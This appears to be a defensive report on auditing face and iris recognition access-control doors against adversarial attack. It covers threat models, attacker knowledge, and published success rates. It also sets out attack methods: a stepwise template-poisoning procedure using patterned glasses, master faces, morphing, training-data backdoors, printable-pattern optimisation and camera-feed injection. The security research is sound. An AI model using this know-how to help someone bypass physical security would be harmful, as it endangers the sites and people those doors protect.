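# Auditing face and iris recognition for access control against adversarial attack: threat models, attacker effort and operating limits

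## How does a face or iris recognition door decide, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

Face recognition and iris recognition are forms of biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. In access control, a camera beside a door, gate or turnstile photographs a person's face or iris (the coloured ring around the pupil), and software compares the picture with a record made when that person enrolled. If the two are similar enough, the lock opens. For faces, the software is now a deep neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of parameters learned from example photographs. Such networks have a well-documented weakness in that someone who searches for an input that produces the wrong answer can often find one, and the input may look harmless to a person. To judge how much this weakness matters at a particular door, auditors need to know how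 the door reaches its decision.

### From the camera to the lock

Suppose an employee taps a card at a laboratory door and looks at the camera. The card number selects her stored record. A detector finds her face and marks a few landmarks on it, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then turns, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result for the network FaceNet in which alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

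Most installations add two checks before they trust a comparison. The first is whether the image is good enough, with the face sharp, well lit and turned to the camera. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows this check as a loop in which a poor picture can prompt another capture. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes a filter that passes only the better images from a surveillance camera to the recognition network. The second check is presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, which tries to tell a real person from an artefact such as a print, a screen or a mask. PAD software only classifies what is in front of the camera. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that certifies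 password-free login products, repeats a note from the international vocabulary standard that PAD cannot infer a person's intent.

Next the network converts the aligned face into a feature vector (also "embedding" or "template"), a fixed-length list of numbers. Training has arranged things so that two pictures of one person usually give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The system compares the new vector *x* with the stored vector *y*, most often by cosine similarity:

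$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The score *S* is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *S* reaches a threshold *T* and the picture has passed the other checks, the controller releases the lock.

Very little of the original picture is left by this point. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives the amount of data at each stage of a system built on ArcFace, a widely used recognition network: about 2 million pixel values in the scene, five landmarks, 12,544 pixels after alignment, 512 numbers in the vector, and a single score. The 512 numbers leave out a great deal that a human guard would notice.

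The threshold has no natural value. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that also uses ArcFace, reports a match above 0.35, while the face-quality study set the threshold at 0.5. *AuraMask* (2026) measures distance instead, so a small number means the same person. Scores from different products are not comparable. Grother shows the scores that four algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A score of 0.4118 from a 2025 Paravision algorithm was a strong match, while 0.562 from a 2014 NEC algorithm was a failed one.

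Even for one network, the right threshold depends on how the image is prepared. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) ran the same image files through eight front ends, which detected, cropped and aligned the face differently, and calibrated a separate threshold for each. Each calibration paired 500 photographs with one another (124,750 pairs), scored every pair, and set the threshold at which 1% passed. That rate would be lax for a door, but the same method applies. An auditor who has the network and the threshold still needs the cropping code to have the complete system.

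An iris reader goes through the same stages with a different camera, because, as Grother notes, brown irises need near-infrared light. Many iris systems compute a distance, so they too open the lock when the number is small.

### One record or the whole list

When an employee presents a card, the system performs verification, a one-to-one comparison to check that the person is the card's owner. Without the card, it would have to perform identification, a one-to-many search of everyone enrolled. Airports can use identification too, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined it for passengers in transit. Many offices like it because nobody has to carry anything.

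The convenience has a price, which NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* works out. If a stranger has probability *FMR* of matching any one record, and the search amounts to *N* separate comparisons, the probability of matching at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - FMR)^N$$

or roughly *N* × *FMR* while that product is small. Take a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 people enrolled, a stranger has about a 4.9% chance of matching somebody, and with 5,000 enrolled about 39%. To bring the 500-person door back to 1 in 10,000, the owner would need a one-to-one rate near 1 in 5 million. NIST attaches a caveat: a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as *N* separate comparisons, and some adjust their scores so that the size of the list makes no difference. For those, only a one-to-many test gives the answer.

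### The threshold and its two errors

A recognition system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that it wrongly rejects. Testers measure the false match rate with zero-effort impostors, people who present their own unaltered face or iris while claiming to be someone else.

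Here is an invented example, with 10,000 impostor comparisons and 1,000 genuine ones scored by the same system:

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | False match rate | Genuine users refused | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.01% | 40 | 4% |

The network is the same in every row. Raising the threshold keeps more strangers out but also turns more staff away, and Innovatrics' manual page *Accuracy* says the right setting depends on the use. According to Grother, the system owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. Owners usually prefer settings towards the bottom row. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for logging in to online services, explain that a person wrongly refused can try again or use another method. They call for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false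 non-match rate under 5%.

A door that allows three tries can admit a stranger up to about three times as often as the rate for one comparison suggests. FIDO Alliance counts its "false accept rate" per transaction, which may include several attempts. The rate is also an average over a population. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother shows that a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000 rose to about 1 in 1,550 for men aged 20 to 35 from some pairings of birth countries. Identical twins are even harder to tell apart.

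### What an adversarial attack changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The alteration is called a perturbation. In the early research literature it was usually a faint pattern of changed pixel values, and Kilany and Mahfouz still describe it as imperceptible to the human eye. At a door it could also be a worn object or a change in the lighting, and it need not be subtle if nobody is watching. An attacker may attempt impersonation, to be accepted as a particular enrolled person, or dodging, to avoid being recognised as themselves. Impersonation is the main concern for most doors. Grother describes its method as "maximize similarity score".

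Let *f(p)* be the vector that the system extracts from a picture *p*. The false match rate is how often the similarity between *f(p)* and the target's stored vector reaches *T* when *p* is a picture of an ordinary stranger. An attacker needs to find only one picture that reaches *T*, among all those they can cause the camera to take. This can be easy even when the false match rate is tiny, because the test sampled only a few thousand natural images from an immense set of possible ones, and an attacker has no reason to choose images at random.

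An attacker who can choose which person to send to the door can have a much higher chance of a false match than the average rate, even without altering an image. Suppose a gang uses the door's own software to score 10,000 volunteers against a target's photograph, then sends the one with the highest score. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the comparisons are treated as independent, the chance that at least one volunteer matches is about 63%. The formula is the same as for one-to-many search, but here the attacker does the searching. Recruiting 10,000 volunteers is impractical, but an optimisation program needs none. It adjusts a perturbation step by step, keeping whatever raises the score, and is not limited to faces that exist.

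There is also evidence that, even without an attacker, false match rates hold only for the kind of picture on which testers measured them. Grother reports that comparisons with an image of just 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores between different people, and that false matches rise when people turn their heads away from the camera. He advises keeping anomalous inputs out of the networks, and an adversarial example is an anomalous input that somebody has selected for its score.

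NIST limits the role of biometrics in login partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The international vocabulary, as the FIDO Alliance reproduces it, says that comparisons between different people, once known as "impostor trials", "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". According to a talk on biometrics summarised in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a system with a low measured false acceptance rate and working anti-spoofing can still be open to attacks on the underlying model.

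The false match rate is still useful. It applies to the opportunist who tries a borrowed card, who may well be the most common intruder. A higher threshold also means an attacker must reach a higher score. But the rate doesn't measure how much effort that takes, which depends on what the attacker knows and can access, either in front of the camera or in the system behind it.

### Why a door is not a benchmark

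Most published accuracy figures come from benchmarks, in which a program compares large numbers of labelled photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz report that accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known benchmark, has risen from 97% to above 99.8%. NIST runs larger tests on images that developers never see. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists some of the comparisons: mugshots with other mugshots, visa photographs with border photographs, and border photographs with kiosk photographs. These tests are good for choosing an algorithm, but Grother says that NIST's benchmarks are not certification or procurement.

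Recognizing people at a door differs from recognizing them in a folder of photographs, in ways that help both the owner and the attacker. The camera stays in one place, so the installer can control the background and much of the light, but an attacker can study the same fixed view and rehearse for it. Legitimate users want to get in, so they will stand on a mark and take off their sunglasses. This lets the owner insist on a narrow "capture envelope", Grother's term for the range of conditions, such as pose, lighting and blur, within which recognition works. One of his examples allows only 5 degrees of turn to either side. Refusing everything outside the envelope also leaves the attacker fewer options.

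A person at a door gets a handful of slow tries before the system locks or a colleague asks questions, while a researcher with a copy of the network can query it a million times overnight. NIST's login guidelines allow five consecutive failures, or ten with adequate presentation attack detection (PAD), before delays begin. These limits offer much less protection if the attacker can search for a working attack elsewhere and bring only the result to the door.

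Recognition doors often have no guard, and many are installed so that the owner need not pay for one. An attentive guard would stop someone wearing garishly patterned spectacles. Errors at a door also have physical consequences. One false acceptance lets a stranger into the server room, and correcting the log afterwards does not remove them, whereas a mislabelled photograph lowers a benchmark score by a fraction of a percentage point.

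### What an audit is and whom it serves

In an audit of a recognition door, people independent of its developer test a named system against written criteria and report what they found, with the evidence. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) points out that such a system has too many possible inputs to test them all and that its inner structure is hard for people to interpret. It concludes that good measured performance leaves some doubt about whether the system works correctly even in normal use, "let alone in the presence of attacks". The paper also stresses that the model is one part of a larger IT system. For a door, that system includes the cable from the camera, the enrolment desk and the person who answers the intercom.

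One party commissions the audit, a laboratory performs it, and others rely on the result. These are often different organisations. The party commissioning it is typically a vendor who wants a certificate or a site owner who wants to know whether to trust the product. Those who rely on the result are the site owner, an insurer or regulator, and the people who work behind the door, who never see the report. Under the FIDO Alliance's scheme, the vendor seeks certification and supplies the test harness, an accredited third-party laboratory runs the tests, and FIDO issues the certificate.

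One entry in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* illustrates what the relying party receives. It lists iProov's Dynamic Liveness, version 9.0.3, tested by Ingenium Biometrics, with a false accept rate of 0.021%, a false reject rate of 0.14%, a 0.00% acceptance rate for impostors using presentation attacks, and an expiry date in January 2028. The certificate covers remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves with their own devices, and not door access. A site owner who wanted to rely on a similar entry for a door would still need to ask which attacks the laboratory tried, how much effort it put into them, and whether the lighting in its test room was similar to the lighting at the door.

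## What might the attacker want, know and have access to?

How hard a recognition system is to fool depends on the attacker, so a threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, means and limits. Suppose a former contractor has no card, is willing to pass as any of the 500 people enrolled, has bought a second-hand terminal of the same make, and can stand at the camera for a few minutes at night. She needs an attack that works through the camera. An administrator who can edit the staff list doesn't need to attack the neural network at all, so a test showing that the system resists the contractor may be irrelevant to the threat he poses.

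*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker by the kind of perturbation, the knowledge of the target system, the goal, and whether the attacker can tailor a perturbation to each picture or must make one that works on many. It tests variations of these against five publicly available face networks. The network designs date from 2015 to 2019, so the success rates are out of date, but the differences between attackers are still useful.

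### What the attacker wants

Some attackers need to impersonate a particular person, because they hold that person's card or want to enter a room only that person can enter. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, measured how hard this is when the changes to the image must also be invisible. Their target was VGG-Face, a network that could recognise 2,622 celebrities, and their attacker had full knowledge of it and could change every pixel. They measured noise as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, and found that it was easy to see above about 2. When random groups of 100 people tried to impersonate one another at a noise level of 1.5, 10.4% of the attacker-target pairs succeeded. Among young white men impersonating each other, the figure was 25.65%. Differences in skin colour made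 impersonation harder than differences in age or gender did.

Li and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary attacker cannot easily pass for an arbitrary victim, but this is true only if the attack must be invisible. They say that an attacker free to add any amount of noise "certainly could impersonate any victim". An attacker at an unattended door does not need to hide the noise, so the 10.4% measures how hard it is to hide an attack from a human observer and is a poor measure of how hard it is to fool the network.

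An attacker who is willing to impersonate anyone enrolled has a much easier job. Let *q* be the share of the population whom she can impersonate with the means she has. If the people enrolled are like a random draw from that population, the chance that she can impersonate at least one of them follows the formula for a stranger in a one-to-many search, with *q* in place of the false match rate, and *q* can be far larger than that rate. Li and colleagues report three attackers in detail. At a noise level of 2, one could impersonate 58% of the other celebrities and the least successful only 6.5%. At that lowest rate, the chance that she can impersonate somebody is about 29% with 5 people enrolled, 74% with 20 and 97% with 50. Real staff lists are not random draws, and the chance will be higher if the workforce resembles the attacker. At a door without cards, she doesn't have to know whom she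 resembles, since the search finds the match for her, but at a door with cards she has to work out whom she can impersonate and get that person's card.

Some researchers have searched for a "master face", a single face that matches many people. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) reports one generated face that in some cases matched over 20% of the identities in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and sets of nine that together matched 40% to 60%. A follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), reports that the share of identities matched ranged from 6% to 60% across six networks. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) reports that master faces generally still worked in simulated presentations to a camera.

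Those numbers depend heavily on the network. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published master faces on six newer networks. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched at most 0.31% of identities, compared with the 17% to 22% that its makers had reported for the networks they optimised it on. Against a random list of ten people, a master face that matches 20% of identities has an 89% chance of matching someone, while one that matches 0.31% has a 3% chance. Terhörst and colleagues think the attack exploits regions where a particular network fails to separate people, and they estimate that a master face would match almost no one on a network that separated everyone perfectly. The attacker's chance of a match therefore grows with the length of the list, but her success rate per person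 depends largely on her knowledge of the network.

Dodging, or avoiding recognition, does not help an attacker at an ordinary door, which stays shut to anyone the system fails to recognise. It helps only where the system admits people by default and looks for a few whom the owner has banned, or where an enrolment desk searches for people who have registered twice. Dodging is also much easier than impersonation, because any wrong answer will do. When the attacker knew nothing about the network, Tong and colleagues' whole-image noise made the five networks misidentify 40% to 87% of faces, but name the intended victim in only 11% to 23% of cases. For a patterned eyeglass frame, the ranges were 3% to 23% and 0% to 2%. A single dodging pattern can also work for many wearers. One face-mask pattern shared by 20 faces succeeded on 56% to 91% of them, whereas *FACESEC* leaves effective shared patterns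 for impersonation as an open problem. Readers should therefore check whether a high success rate in this literature refers to dodging or impersonation before applying it to a lock.

The attacker may also be an enrolled insider who wants to let an outsider in. The insider can lend a card, sit for as many photographs as the attack requires, and be chosen for looking like the outsider. Most importantly, the insider can legitimately influence what the system stores about them.

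### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks full knowledge, and one option is to build or download a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the real target. Researchers call this transfer. Tong and colleagues tested four levels of attacker knowledge. Where the attacker lacked a component, they built a substitute with different training images, different network designs, or both. The table gives the impersonation success rates for two of the five networks.

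| Target and perturbation | Knows nothing | Knows training images | Knows network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, whole-image noise | 23% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet, eyeglass frame | 0% | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| FaceNet, face mask | 0% | 0% | 26% | 99% |
| ArcFace101, whole-image noise | 14% | 16% | 42% | 96% |
| ArcFace101, eyeglass frame | 0% | 0% | 3% | 58% |
| ArcFace101, face mask | 1% | 1% | 4% | 73% |

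The frames and masks were digital overlays that nobody wore. Each rate rests on 100 test pictures, so one percentage point is one picture, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The networks were also classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people, whereas most doors use networks that compare two pictures. In a separate experiment on networks of that kind, black-box impersonation with frames, stickers and masks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and whole-image noise succeeded much more often. Even a rate under 10% should not reassure a site owner too much, because an attacker who is willing to pass as anyone enrolled has many possible targets.

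Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the network's design matters far more than knowing its training data. Their results support this but may not generalize. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) measured how well a different attack transferred between four networks and found no clear trend. Against FaceNet, a substitute with the same design but different training data succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 13% for a substitute with a different design but the same training data. An auditor who relies on the vendor keeping the design secret is therefore relying on one experiment with one family of attacks. Secrecy may also offer little protection, because anyone can download ArcFace, and an attacker who correctly guesses that a product contains the public version starts at the right-hand side of the table.

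The 2020 study by Li and colleagues makes transfer look less effective than it can be. They took 10,000 pictures that VGG-Face accepted as the victim and gave them to a second network, AlexNet, which recognised the victim in none of them, though it misidentified most. But the program that generated the noise used a single substitute and stopped as soon as VGG-Face gave the desired answer, which left no margin for a network that responds slightly differently. In one of Tong and colleagues' dodging experiments on FaceNet, replacing a single substitute with a group of them and smoothing the search raised success from 42% to 83%. The same techniques made almost no difference for stickers.

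More recent attacks assume that the attacker has a group of substitute networks. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation method that builds its changes with an image generator, optimises against three networks and attacks a fourth that its attacker cannot access. Such results don't carry over directly to a door, because an attacker who succeeds at the lax threshold used in the test may well fail at a strict one. Before any attack, unaltered pictures of one person already passed as the target in 4.31% of cases on average, and in 13.60% for the worst combination of network and dataset. A door set to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept about 0.01%.

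An attacker who doesn't have the model may still be able to query it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used a program that could only submit pairs of pictures to ArcFace and read back the similarity scores. In about 10,000 queries, it designed a grey forehead patch that lowers the wearer's similarity to their own photograph. In digital tests with the patch, ArcFace failed to match 80.7% of genuine pairs, and FaceNet, which the program had never queried, failed on 86.4%. Part of the FaceNet result has little to do with the queries, since pasting on a stranger's forehead achieved 68.2% there (and 5.7% on ArcFace). The goal was dodging, so these rates don't transfer to impersonation. The query count is more useful, because it can be converted into attack time. At 10 requests per second, which the paper gives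 as the paid default for Microsoft's face service, 10,000 queries take 17 minutes. At a door, with ten seconds per try and no lockout, they would take 28 hours.

At most doors, an attacker sees only whether the door opens, not a match score. An impersonator learns very little from this, because every failed attempt looks the same. Some search methods need only a yes or no, but they typically start from an input that the system accepts and gradually change it to look more like the attacker, and someone with a mask good enough to be accepted can already get in. Attackers are more likely to search on a purchased terminal or a publicly available recognition network, so a threat model that limits queries at the door should also specify whether the attacker can buy the product.

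### In front of the camera or behind it

A presentation attack happens in front of the sensor, with a mask, print, screen or worn accessory. An injection attack feeds false image data into the system behind the camera. The two need different defences, and much confusion comes from citing results for one as evidence about the other.

Faint per-pixel noise suits an attacker who can alter the image after the camera captures it, because they have to know the exact picture the network will receive, add a calculated amount to each pixel, and deliver the result intact. A person standing at a door controls objects, their own appearance and the light, and the lens, sensor and cropping step then alter whatever they have prepared. Li and colleagues found that the noise is fragile even without a camera involved. At a noise level of 2, noise made for one photograph of the attacker succeeded for 39.9%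 of pairs, but the rate fell to 2.28% when the same noise had to work on two photographs and to 0.6% for three. More noise can compensate, at least partly, but in their example the required level rose from 1.75 for one photograph to 7.89 for three, which is plainly visible. A door camera never takes the same photograph twice, so an attacker there needs large, deliberate changes that survive many views. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that such physical attacks have improved but often still require fabrication, equipment or tuning to one identity.

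An attacker who can replace the camera's video feed often has little need for adversarial noise, because they can send a video of the victim instead. Lovisotto and colleagues exclude digital access to the sensor from their threat model because someone with that access could control the inputs "perfectly and effortlessly". Noise becomes useful when a person also looks at the image and must see the attacker's face in it, as when a guard watches a monitor or a clerk checks an enrolment photograph. A 100% success rate for a white-box, per-pixel attack therefore assumes a level of access that, at most doors, would give the attacker an easier way in.

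Injection is a familiar threat in remote identity checks, where people use their own phones or computers. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes software that imitates a physical camera and passes false footage to the liveness check. The footage may be synthetic, or a real camera may film the attacker while a deepfake program replaces his face with the victim's. The attacker can install this software because he owns the device. At a door the site owns the camera, so he would have to open the housing, reach the cable or network, or find a flaw in the terminal.

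The security company Kaspersky found 24 flaws in a face-recognition terminal made by ZKTeco. The terminal also accepted QR codes, and a code containing a simple database command was enough to pass authentication. Kaspersky says that attackers could also read or change the list of users and download their photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal*, such terminals guard sites including nuclear power plants, and an attacker could use one flaw to pass as the most recent legitimate user. None of these attacks requires fooling a neural network, so an audit of the network alone would have missed them.

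The stolen photographs also matter for attacks at the camera. heise online's *Europol sheds light on the weaknesses of biometric identification* reports Europol's warning that attackers can use weakly protected biometric data from one system against others. An attacker who now has access only to the camera may previously have had access to the database, so the threat model has to cover what that earlier access could have given them.

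### Attacks on what the system has stored or learned

The access system compares a live vector with a stored one, using a symmetric similarity score. Moving the stored vector towards the attacker's therefore helps as much as moving the live vector towards the victim's. It may help more, because the attacker can then present an unaltered face any number of times, leaving nothing for the liveness check to detect.

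The simplest way to do this is at enrolment. In a morphing attack, someone blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. *Biometrie als KI-Anwendungsfeld*, an overview by Germany's federal information security office (BSI), explains that a recognition system will then match either person to the falsified record. Morphs are usually found in photographs for identity documents, but they work equally well for an employee with an accomplice if the enrolment desk accepts a picture the employee supplies. Accepting supplied pictures also makes attacks with per-pixel noise possible, because the file arrives exactly as the attacker made it. Taking the photograph at the desk prevents both attacks, unless whoever runs the desk is part of the scheme.

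Later changes to the record are harder to supervise. Faces age and people grow beards, so some systems add newly accepted pictures to a person's stored template. Lovisotto and colleagues worked out how an outsider could exploit this with a single photograph of the victim:

1. The attacker computes a series of coloured eyeglass patterns that move his own face step by step towards the victim's in the network's feature space.
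2. He presents a version just close enough to the victim for the system to accept it, and the system adds that picture to the victim's template.
3. The template now covers a slightly wider region, so the next pattern can be closer to his own face.
4. Eventually the system accepts him without glasses, and continues to accept the victim, who notices nothing.

In a simulation of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, an attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary pictures. Over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten added pictures when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, compared with around 15% when the attacker had only a substitute network. A single added picture was enough in 1% to 4% of cases when the system compared a new face with the average of the stored ones, and in 38% to 61% when it compared the face with the nearest stored picture.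 The glasses were digital overlays, so these figures don't show how well the attack would work at a real door. The thresholds also accepted roughly 1% to 3% of ordinary impostors, so a door with a stricter threshold should resist the attack better than the figures suggest.

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a defence. The malicious pictures all shift the template in one direction, so the system can flag consecutive updates that point the same way. This caught over 99% of attacks by the second added picture, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own pictures. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of legitimate updates, or up to 14% when the user had started wearing glasses. They tested the defence only against their original attack, and an attacker who knew of the check would presumably vary the direction. According to BSI, no effective defence exists against attackers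 who adapt to countermeasures, although countermeasures can make them work harder.

Whether any of this applies at a particular site depends on whether the templates update, how strict a match the update needs, and whether the user must confirm it with a PIN. Product sheets rarely list these settings, so the auditor has to find them out. A PIN protects against the outsider with the glasses but not against the insider, who knows it. Lovisotto and colleagues describe how Apple's Face ID also learned from a rejected face if the correct passcode followed promptly. At a door with a similar rule, an employee could let a friend be refused and then type the code.

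An attacker's earliest point of access is the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored examples to the training set so that the finished network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) gives the example of subtle make-up that causes a face network to recognise one man as another, and points out that the person who assembles the dataset may be the attacker. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) shows that the liveness check can also contain a backdoor. The site owner cannot inspect data that a supplier collected years ago, and testing the finished product is unlikely to help much because only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like.

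## How freely can an attacker change what the camera sees?

An attacker who controls the cable behind a door camera can change every pixel value in the image. The former contractor standing in front of the camera can't edit pixels directly, but she can wear patterned glasses, paint her face, hold up a photograph or bring a lamp. Each of these gives her some quantities to adjust, such as the colours on the glasses or the angle of a painted stripe. The number of quantities she can adjust independently is her number of degrees of freedom. More degrees of freedom often make an attacker stronger, but some attacks have worked by adjusting only three values, and many changes that fool a network on a computer stop working when printed.

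### The attack as a search

Let *p* be an ordinary picture of the attacker, *f* the network that turns a picture into a vector, *y* the stored vector of the person she wants to impersonate, and *S* the similarity score. Write Δ for the set of changes she is able to make, and *A(p, δ)* for the picture that reaches the network after she makes the change δ. Her problem is then

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; S\big(f(A(p,\delta)),\, y\big)$$

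and she gets past the matcher if the best score she finds reaches the threshold *T*. (For dodging, *y* is her own record and she looks for the lowest score.) The threat model fixes *A* and Δ, and a network that is easy to fool over one set of changes can be hard to fool over another.

Early research studied a small change to every pixel. Here *A(p, δ)* is simply *p* + δ, and no entry of δ may exceed a bound ε:

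$$\Delta = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023) explain in *AdvBiom* that the limit keeps the altered picture looking like the attacker to a human observer. The quickest method, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether raising or lowering each value would help the attack, then moves every value by ε in that direction. In their dodging example, ArcFace declared a match at a similarity score of 0.36 or higher. One step left an altered photograph of Tiger Woods with a score of 0.27 against the original. Repeating the step lowered the score to 0.12 but left a more visible pattern.

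With a patch, the attacker may change only a small region but can give it any colours she likes. If *m* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies value by value, then

$$A(p,\delta) = (1-m)\odot p + m\odot\delta, \qquad 0 \le \delta_i \le 255$$

A pattern worn as glasses, a mask or face paint bends and turns with the head, so *A* has to include a rendering step that computes how the pattern appears in the camera image. Δ is limited to patterns that someone can print or paint.

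A lamp changes the whole picture by a single rule. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, present an attack named AdvColor that models coloured light with three numbers, *r*, *g* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. Their program converts every pixel to a grey level *L* and then tints it:

$$L = 0.3R + 0.59G + 0.11B, \qquad (R,G,B) \rightarrow (rL,\; gL,\; bL)$$

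These sets differ greatly in size. A network such as ArcFace takes a colour picture 112 pixels square, which holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. The eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) cover about 6.5% of the aligned picture, or roughly 2,450 values at this size. The face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* needs only a few values.

| What the attacker changes | Adjustable values | Limit on the change |
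|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 37,632 | A few steps out of 255, if nobody must notice |
| An eyeglass frame | About 2,450 | Colours that a printer can reproduce |
| Painted stripes | A width, an angle and three values per colour | Stripes at least a sixteenth of the picture wide |
| The colour of the light | 3 | Whatever the lamp can produce |

### Why a few values can be enough

Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the similarity score. If *gᵢ* is the rate at which the score rises with pixel value *i*, changing each value by a small amount *δᵢ* changes the score by about Σ *gᵢδᵢ*. Moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score therefore gains about ε Σ |*gᵢ*|. Because the sum has tens of thousands of terms, a tiny ε can be enough. Sharif and colleagues tested 20 simulated attackers who could alter the whole face, against a network trained to recognise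 2,622 celebrities. All 20 successfully impersonated randomly chosen targets, with pixel values changed by an average of 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The same arithmetic explains how a pair of glasses can fool a network. If every value mattered equally, a frame covering 6.5% of the values would have to change each one about 15 times as much, or by at most 26 steps. A printed frame can easily change a value by 100 steps. This estimate is crude, because networks are far from linear over changes this large, but it fits the results. In tests on a computer, the frames succeeded in 91.67% of impersonation attempts against the celebrity network, and in every attempt against two networks that could identify 10 and 143 people.

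Giving an attacker more freedom to change what the camera sees can't make the best possible attack worse, but it makes that attack harder to find. Kaznacheev and colleagues demonstrated this with a forehead patch that was grey and left-right symmetrical in its standard form. The patch's success rate in dodging ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 70.1% when they allowed colour, and to 65.4% when they dropped the symmetry requirement instead. The standard patch was still allowed in both cases, so each search must have missed at least one better patch.

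The program may also have found patterns that worked on the few pictures it used but transferred poorly to others. The results on FaceNet, which the program never queried, suggest this. Adding colour made the patch 28 percentage points less effective there, compared with 11 on ArcFace.

A small set most helps an attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers. Ten settings for each of three values give 1,000 combinations, which a program could try in turn, whereas ten settings for each of 37,632 values give a number of combinations that is 37,633 digits long. Cao and colleagues' program needed an average of 34 answers from a liveness check to find a tint that made the check accept a picture of a print or screen. The program tests 30 tints in each round, so it did little better than guessing. Of four established methods that could alter pixels individually, by up to the same maximum amount, the most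 efficient needed 189 answers.

That task was easier than impersonation in one respect, because the picture already showed the victim's face and the tint only had to reverse a verdict of "fake". Dodging also takes little effort. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite an attack that adjusts only the position and rotation of ordinary stickers and has a success rate of 76.3% against FaceNet. A strip of a stranger's forehead achieved a rate not far below that against the same model, without any search.

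Changing only a small part of the picture is much less likely to work when an attacker wants to impersonate a particular person to a network she has never seen. In Tong and colleagues' tests, an eyeglass frame almost never achieved this, while noise over the whole picture sometimes did. The attacker therefore seems to need as much freedom to change the picture as she can get, and she has little of it at a door.

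### From the screen to a real face

Printing alone destroys most invisible perturbations. When Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 steps per pixel, more than 13 times the 1.7-step change that had fooled the celebrity network. They concluded that such whole-face noise was far from practical and changed the program's objective to penalize anything that a printer or camera would lose.

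One penalty is for roughness. Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so the program keeps down the total variation of the pattern:

$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The other penalty is for colours outside the printer's range. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to a set *C* of 30 reproducible colours. The "non-printability score" of a colour *q* is its distance from each of these, multiplied together:

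$$NPS(q) = \prod_{c \in C} |q - c|$$

If *q* equals any colour in the set, one factor is zero, so the score is zero. Printers also shift the colours they can reproduce, so the researchers measured the shift and adjusted the colours they requested to compensate.

The pattern must also keep working when the wearer moves. The usual solution is to optimise the average result over many simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation:

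$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\; S\big(f(t(A(p,\delta))),\, y\big)$$

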